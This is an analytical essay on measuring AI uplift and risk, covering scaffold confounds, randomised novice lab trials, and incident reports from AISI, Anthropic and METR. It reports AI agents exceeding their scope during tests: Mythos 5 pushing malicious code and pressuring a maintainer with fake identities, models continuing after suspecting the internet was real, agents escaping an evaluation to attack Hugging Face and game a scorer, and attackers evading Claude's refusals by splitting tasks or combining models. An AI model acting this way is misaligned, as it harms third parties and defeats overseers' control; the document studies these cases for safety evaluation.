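GLM 5.3 did better with the first harness and MiniMax M3 with the second, so which harness looks better depends on the model tested. Part of this difference may be accidental, because GLM 5.3 lost two runs to a software defect in DeepSeek's harness that cut off its tool calls. With five tasks per model, each task is worth up to 0.2, so the two lost runs could account for the whole gap in the first row.

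Small samples make scaffold effects hard to measure even when the software works. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with each of four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. But repeating one combination with identical settings moved the score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, or half the largest scaffold effect. An interaction between model and scaffold is even more sensitive to chance than a single gain, because it is calculated from four uncertain scores instead of two.

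Scaffolds can also have different effects on different tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that if researchers use a scaffold on only one benchmark, they can't tell its effect from a peculiarity of that benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 results from safety tests, which measure how models behave more than what they are capable of. Scaffolding had a small average effect, and differences in its effect between benchmarks explained about three times as much of the variation. A scaffold with an average effect close to zero may therefore make a model safer on one test and more dangerous on another.

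Expertise built into the scaffold is harder to control for, because supplying expertise is often the scaffold's purpose. Equal budgets and more runs won't remove it. Testers can at least try the scaffold on targets its developers had never seen, to check that they hadn't written in the solutions. They can also run it with a much weaker model, as they would to judge a hint in a prompt. Haiku 3.5's success with Incalmo suggests that much of the expertise is in the software.

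### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and broke into a handful of their targets. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Real attacks have no control group, so this case doesn't show how much the harness added.

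That percentage measures who performed the steps, not how much each part contributed. A password cracker may make millions of guesses after its owner presses one key, but the owner planned the break-in. In GTG-1002, people chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, a person spent only 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude 1 to 4 hours, but the attack did not proceed until that person approved it.

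The attackers' own software also contributed a good deal. It divided each attack into small tasks, kept track of progress and passed results from one session to the next. It also helped get past Claude's refusals, because each task looked legitimate on its own and the operators claimed to work for security companies. The tools were overwhelmingly ordinary open-source programs such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic describes the custom development as "integration rather than novel capabilities".

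Claude's own work was uneven. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

Outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic made it sound. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". The false identities and small tasks partly answer Tentler's objection. But Anthropic published no prompts or logs with its account, so outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure or see how hard it was to get Claude to cooperate. The Stack quotes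 a harsher accusation from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that Anthropic was using dubious studies to have open-source models "regulated out of existence". That accusation is about Anthropic's motives, so even if true, it wouldn't show how much Claude did.

The campaign's speed, which peaked at several operations per second, is weak evidence that an autonomous model was at work, because an ordinary script can send requests just as fast. Anthropic argues that the speed proves it, but its other evidence is better. Claude reportedly wrote attack code for particular flaws and read through large amounts of stolen data to sort it by intelligence value. Skilled people do this kind of work, but scanners and password crackers don't.

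In a separate summary, Anthropic says that each phase of the attack required three developments in AI together, including models that can act in loops with little supervision and models that can use software tools. This implies that the attack would have failed if any one of them had been missing, but one observed campaign can't confirm that. Researchers could test it on a simulated network by running similar attack software with an older model, and then with a fixed script that calls the same tools. If the script got nearly as far, the critics would be right that Anthropic had given Claude too much credit. Until somebody runs such a test, the most plausible reading of Anthropic's account is that Claude replaced many hours of skilled labour in an operation that used mostly familiar methods and tools.

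## How much depends on the person using the system?

The GTG-1002 attackers had to check Claude's findings, and Heelan had to pick out the few good reports in o3's output. Someone without their skills could have received the same output and been unable to use it.

A person who gets a harmful answer still has to spot its mistakes, fill in what it leaves out, obtain the necessary materials or access, and then do the work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticizes red teams for stopping once harmful content appears. A team that stops there doesn't find out whether the person could do any of this. Many teams also publish only a short summary that nobody can reproduce. The paper instead proposes a framework for measuring uplift on harmful tasks, which it calls harmful capability uplift.

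### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people, divide them at random into two groups, and give one group the AI system. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill at the start. The control group, which doesn't get the system, should keep search engines, textbooks and other ordinary resources, since a real attacker would have them. Otherwise the researchers would credit the AI system with help that anyone can find on the web.

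Uplift can mean the success rate with the AI system minus the rate without it, or the first rate divided by the second. These two measures can rank threats in opposite orders. Suppose a system raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 1% and expert teams' from 40% to 60%. The ratio is 10 for the novices and 1.5 for the teams, but the difference is 0.9 percentage points for the novices and 20 for the teams. If 1,000 novices and 10 teams try, the system produces about nine extra successes among the novices and two among the teams. A threat model therefore needs an estimate of how many people of each kind are likely to try.

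*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity researchers are estimating, or the direction of the effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* prefers the ratio, partly because it has no units and so can be compared between studies that score people in different ways. Such comparisons can mislead, because many earlier studies graded written plans, and doubling a grade from 20 to 40 out of 100 doesn't necessarily double the chance of success. If no plan graded below 80 would work, for example, the chance of success stays at zero.

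The ratio also fails when nobody in the control group succeeds, because c, the denominator, is then zero. The framework treats an infinite ratio as a sign that the system has given people a new ability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But a small control group can produce this result by luck. If 2% of people could succeed without AI, a control group of 25 would contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group with AI would then make the ratio infinite.

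The framework adds a third condition, in which the AI system works alone. Suppose 10% of people succeed by themselves, the model succeeds by itself in 30% of attempts, and people using the model succeed 36% of the time. The uplift ratio is 3.6, but people with the model do only 1.2 times as well as the model alone, so the person adds little. If the model scored zero alone, the same 36% would depend on people turning its output into a result. Without the third condition, researchers couldn't tell these cases apart. The model's score alone still depends partly on the testers' skill, because someone has to write its prompt. Otto found a plugin flaw with two free models, but there was no comparison with her working alone or the models working alone, so it's hard to say how much she or the models contributed.

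### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked independently on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus.

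The participants received goals but no instructions. Those in the first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result. Both groups had received four hours of training in using language models.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because only nine people in the trial succeeded.

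There was no significant difference on any single task either. The closest was growing cells, at which 68.8% of novices succeeded with language models and 55.3% with the internet alone. Without a control group to show that more than half could learn the technique without AI, the first figure would have sounded alarming.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible effects. It pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) The probability that there is some benefit is 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than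 the comparison they registered in advance.

The group with language models also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be.

### What the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that language models would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of 21.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the actual counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain of the expected size, at least for novices like those in the trial using mid-2025 models.

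The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller gain. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that a study have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold increase, since it would almost certainly have detected a rise from 6.6% to 33%. Whether it was too small depends on how large an increase would be worrying.

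Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They may have expected the risk to rise less than the uplift because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Their risk estimates also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

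The trial leaves out several of those other obstacles. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial also measures the average result for ordinary volunteers, whereas a real attacker might be unusually determined or spend far longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, or as an estimate of what people could do with additional scaffolds and tools.

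### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The weak result has two main explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, in which case better models might not help much. Or the models may have given bad advice, in which case newer ones could help considerably more. The first explanation fits the finding that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video can show a technique instead of only describing it.

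In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found evidence for the second. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, they studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which people had to choose the right materials and method before doing any work by hand. A good enough model could make this choice without any practical skill.

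In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group had requested the correct materials and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested a range of materials that happened to include the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their final attempt and found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Among those 29, the success rate for the practical work was 41%.

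That figure may be too high for novices in general. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't show how much more. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

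*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the first explanation treats very different skills as one. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. More people than expected learned to grow cells without a teacher, but so few completed all three core tasks that combining such skills must still be difficult.

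Novices gained much more when they worked entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks that took up to 13 hours. It reports that the novices with models did substantially better than those without, and also outperformed experts. On a computer, a person may be able to submit a model's answer almost unchanged, which nobody can do in a laboratory. Attacks on software are closer to the computer tasks in this respect, so Hong and colleagues' result is a poor guide to how much a novice hacker would gain.

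### Trained scientists and organised groups

A trial with novices mainly tests whether a system gives people an ability they lacked. Scientists may already be able to do the task, so a useful test for them might measure the time they save, the quality of their designs, or whether they can work outside their own speciality. An organised group can also divide the work, for example between a member who knows the science and one who knows how to get good answers from a model.

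Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes tests with several groups of people. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards for general release. In one chemistry test, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but one unusually weak chemist in the three-person control group could have greatly affected the result.

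The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

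With so few teams, the ranking shows little. If all six were equally good, the top two places would both go to non-specialists one time in five. Anthropic's interpretation predicts equal performance, but the teams would also perform equally if specialist knowledge had never mattered much for this task. To separate these explanations, the exercise needed to test specialists and non-specialists both with and without the model, as in a scaffold test. Anthropic tested both groups only with the model. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but no team tried this. The language-model experts may also deserve some of the credit, since Hong and colleagues' novices had no such experts to help them.

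Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true because CB-2 requires a model to replace the rare specialists that a team lacks, and a team that already has good scientists can benefit from much less help than that.

The model's weaknesses matter less to experts, who can recognise and reject a bad plan that a novice may spend weeks following. Expert testers found that the model produced few new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and recovered badly from its mistakes. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. In another exercise, teams of non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a biological attack plan, but every plan had critical gaps.

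Such self-reports are weak evidence. During Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Independent experts also graded some of the work in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. It described its CB-2 verdict as much less clear than its verdicts on earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

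### Slow trials and fast models

A common objection to running more trials is that they are too slow. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, largely agrees in a post for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the project took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, and Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

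He proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test individual models in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. The plan assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a formula of this kind to the results of past trials:

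U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight that best fits past results. Developers could then reserve human trials for occasional checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

Very little data exists to fit such a formula. Four of the nine evaluations that the framework lists have no published ratio. The published ratios depend heavily on the task, and Claude Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 on one task and 1.82 on another. Benchmarks can also be poor predictors of what people achieve. Righetti points out that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about their own specialities, and many experts were then surprised by how little language models helped novices in the laboratory.

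Trials with experts would be harder still because, as Righetti notes, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the research is new. They would also need harmless tasks that predict performance on harmful ones. The framework proposes first checking whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar harmless tasks, although this can't prove that they also predict performance in an attack. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. Even a small trial, in which half the teams worked on a harmless research problem without AI, would provide the comparison that Anthropic's crop exercise lacked.

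## How much depends on what the system can reach?

Testers can keep the model, scaffold and user the same and change only the system's access. Suppose a model can write working exploits and its scaffold lets it run commands. On a computer with no network connection, the system can damage only that computer. A network connection lets it attack other computers, and an employee's password may let it into them without an exploit. Running time matters too, as GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser showed. If several copies of the system can leave messages for one another, each can build on what the others have found. All of these are affordances in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, and a system can gain more of them during a run.

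### Inside or outside the network

A tester can vary where an attack starts while keeping the target and the instructions the same. A result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows that the starting point can easily differ from the one the testers planned. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models had to take control of the research department's computers, starting with a network connection but no passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. Twelve successes in a row would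 happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below about 78%.

However, a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do from inside such a network, but it doesn't show that they could get in. Mathur reports that the next version will test models from one starting point outside the network and one inside. If a model always succeeded from inside and never from outside, getting in would be the main obstacle, although twelve failures in twelve attempts from outside would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

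Many published results depend on the access an attacker starts with. AISI designs its simulated networks so that attacks begin after the intruder has gained some access. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, they concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. TechInformed notes that this finding applies only when somebody directs the model and gives it initial access to the network. A headline that leaves out these conditions suggests that the model needs neither.

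The time limit can change the conclusion just as much. In Zero Energy, the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished at least half. Without the limit, the two models look equally capable. AISI has found more generally that raising the compute limit changes which tasks AI agents can solve and how fast the field appears to progress.

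A long attack also gives defenders longer to notice it. The simulated company had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system to respond to an intrusion. A further test could add a response team and change nothing else.

### AISI's 122 runs on the open internet

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that AI agents, each a running copy of a model in its scaffold, had been acting against real people and organisations during a test. AISI had run seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

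AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

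In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target may install. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. This shows that the system could plan and sustain a deception against a real person, but not that it could carry out the attack successfully. AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases the system nearly succeeded.

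The evidence about propensity is more important because nobody had asked for any of this, but it comes from unusual conditions. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since an agent also broke the limits in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

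Real people were affected because the agents had internet access. Without it, the same decisions would have produced only failed connections. Access doesn't explain why the agents made those decisions, because agents took no unsanctioned action in the other 112 runs. No agent had to break out of its test environment, since AISI had supplied the connection.

### The same kind of attack in simulation

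A live incident is a poor way to estimate how often a model behaves like this, and repeating it on the real internet would be reckless. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, who work at or with AISI, therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). The model had to solve a hard security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated the responses to the tested model's actions. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with the cyber classifiers off.

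GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. All three models had the same apparent access, so access can't explain the gap, which could reflect either capability or propensity. The measure counts attempts even when the simulated maintainer blocks them, so it mostly measures propensity. But many runs ended earlier because the model got stuck creating an account, and a more capable model would get stuck less often.

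One of the experiments does isolate propensity. On the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing, it attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attempted the attack in 4 of 49. The added sentence reduced neither the model's skill nor its access, so the drop from 52% to 8% must be a change in how readily Astra used them. The 29.2% figure therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

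The lack of a human supervisor probably mattered too. In these ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to carry on and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks. But Astra sometimes went ahead after noting that the message was probably automatic, so it was not simply misled.

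AISI later ran eight models through the same kind of scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, also read the models' written reasoning to find out why they stopped when they did:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
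| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two models have the same score for what may be opposite reasons. If GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no practical way forward, it might attack more often in a setting with fewer barriers, such as one where it already had an account, while Opus 5.5 might not. A tester could check this by giving both models an account and running them again. The reasons in the table are only a rough guide, because models often gave several, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

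Another problem with simulations is that a model may notice them. In 89% of runs, Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that somebody was testing their conduct, so they probably attacked less freely than they would on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of these models' good behaviour was due to this suspicion.

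OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order to AISI's. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results don't necessarily contradict AISI's. A model can behave well in office work and still break limits in a hard security challenge with no apparent solution, so a single figure for its propensity to break limits is of little use.

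### Evaluations that were online by mistake

Two days after AISI detected its incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations. These incidents were separate from AISI's, but one also involved Mythos 5, and the others involved Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests with it.

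Anthropic's later assessment describes what the models did with the connection. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. The testers' mistake had already widened the model's access, and its own actions widened it further. Opus 4.7 misidentified a real company as its fictional target because the two had similar names. The internal model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it identified them as real.

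Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it has since changed its mind. In one experiment, it re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs.

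Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when a reminder about scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. These experiments measure propensity, because they change what the model has been told while its apparent access stays the same. They also suggest that a warning at the start of a run as long as these, which lasted 10 to 34 hours, may have little effect by the end.

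Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. This is compatible with its criticism of the models, because the harm required both a connection and a model that would use it.

Afterwards, Anthropic hardened its test environments, added more thorough monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a challenge that has no solution within the permitted scope. Its original review covered about 141,000 records of test runs but left out a set that also had internet access, so it missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of roughly 481 million records then found nothing else as serious. The lesson for testers is to measure a system's access during the test, because the setup documents may be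 wrong.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in simulation to see whether its newer models were safer. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the same two newer models attempted to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests measure different behaviors, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by scoring alone. Both teams agree that the newer models behave better than Mythos 5, but neither test is a good guide to how often they would misbehave in another setting.

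### Can a group do what one agent can't?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 differs from both of these cases because nobody gave the agents access to the company. According to Help Net Security, they broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation. The attack also involved far more agents. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

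These numbers show that the agents coordinated, but not that the group had an ability a single agent lacked. As with repeated sampling, 1,200 agents working separately, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking in, would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

Agents can gain a further advantage by sharing information. Suppose an attack needs two pieces of information, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each, independently of the other. One agent finds both 1% of the time. If ten agents can't communicate, the chance that at least one finds both is about 10%. If they share everything, the group has both pieces as long as at least one agent finds each, and the chance rises to (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or about 42%.

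Even this might not be a capability that belongs only to groups. A single agent that could search ten times as long and remember everything would also succeed about 42% of the time. To find out whether the group itself matters, a red team would need to compare three set-ups in simulation, all with the same model and the same total computing:

- many agents that can exchange messages
- the same number of agents with no contact
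- one agent that runs for much longer and keeps good notes

If the communicating agents succeeded much more often than the others, that would be good evidence of a group capability. If the single long run did as well, the group would be better described as a fast way to use computing power. Speed could still be dangerous, because defenders would have less time to react.

The message board may also have changed what the agents were inclined to do. An agent that sees hundreds of others attacking a company may treat the attack as part of the task. Testers could separate this effect from the effect of shared knowledge by running one version of the board with only technical findings and another with only plans and encouragement. If the second version made more agents join the attack, the group would be affecting their propensity to attack.

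All of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent working alone, so one agent can be enough to break into a real organisation. But those agents were already online and had different targets, so it remains possible that no single agent in OpenAI's evaluation could have reached Hugging Face.

### Hazards from combinations

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had raised the problem of combinations before these incidents, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They considered an attacker with two models, a powerful one that refuses harmful requests and another that complies with anything but is too weak to do much damage. The attacker gives the powerful model the difficult parts of the job that look harmless, and gives the weak one the easy but plainly malicious parts. They found that such pairs produced harmful results, including vulnerable code and hacking scripts, at much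 higher rates than either model alone. A developer that tests only its own model could correctly find that it never produces anything malicious, and still miss its contribution to the harm.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a standard text in safety engineering, treats safety as a property of a whole system and argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. In AISI's incident, the internet connection worked properly and the classifiers were off on purpose. Both choices were common practice in testing and had good reasons. The danger came from combining them with a hard task, unclear rules about the internet and a model willing to deceive people.

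This view can wrongly make every part look equally responsible. In AISI's later tests, the rate of attempted attacks ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the model, even though the scenarios and apparent access were the same. Interactions matter, but some models are much more dangerous than others in the same surroundings.

Testing every combination of conditions is expensive. Suppose a red team wants to test four levels of network access, three sets of credentials, three time limits, three group sizes and three versions of the instructions, each with safeguards on and off. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 648 set-ups. With 50 runs of each, at $168 a run (the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes in Zero Energy), testing one model on one target would cost about $5.4 million. This is nearly three times the cost of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and the team would have to start again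 for the next model.

Software testers often save money by making sure that every pair of settings appears together at least once. Here, that would take fewer than 20 set-ups and would find a hazard that depends on two conditions, such as an internet connection and a long time limit, but it could easily miss one that depends on four. Anthropic's account contains a real example. Before its incidents, the company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

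A threat model can narrow the choice to combinations that somebody is likely to use. A team can also rule out whole groups of combinations by limiting access, because a system that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone there, whatever its instructions say. This only works if the limit holds. When AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment in April 2026, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

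## Was Claude Mythos Preview's bug-finding ability in the model or the scaffold?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Within two days, a security startup called AISLE argued that small, cheap models could do much of the same work, and that the real advantage lay in the software around the model. Other groups then ran their own tests. Several tests used the same two flaws, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, but the testers gave their models very different amounts of help.

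### Anthropic's claim

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold. It puts a program and its source code in a sealed environment and runs Claude Code with a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model first ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then start from different files, read the code, and run the program to test their suspicions. Each copy reports either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration. A final copy checks whether the reports are real and important. The model therefore chooses where to look within a procedure that people wrote.

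About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The testers searched for unknown flaws partly to rule out the possibility that the model was remembering them. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. A flaw nobody has reported can't be in the training data, so the model can't have recalled that particular flaw and must have worked it out. This still doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

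Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its older models in two tests. In the first, the models tried to write working exploits for flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. The target lacked Firefox's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Because the models started from known flaws, the test provides no evidence of how well they can find new ones.

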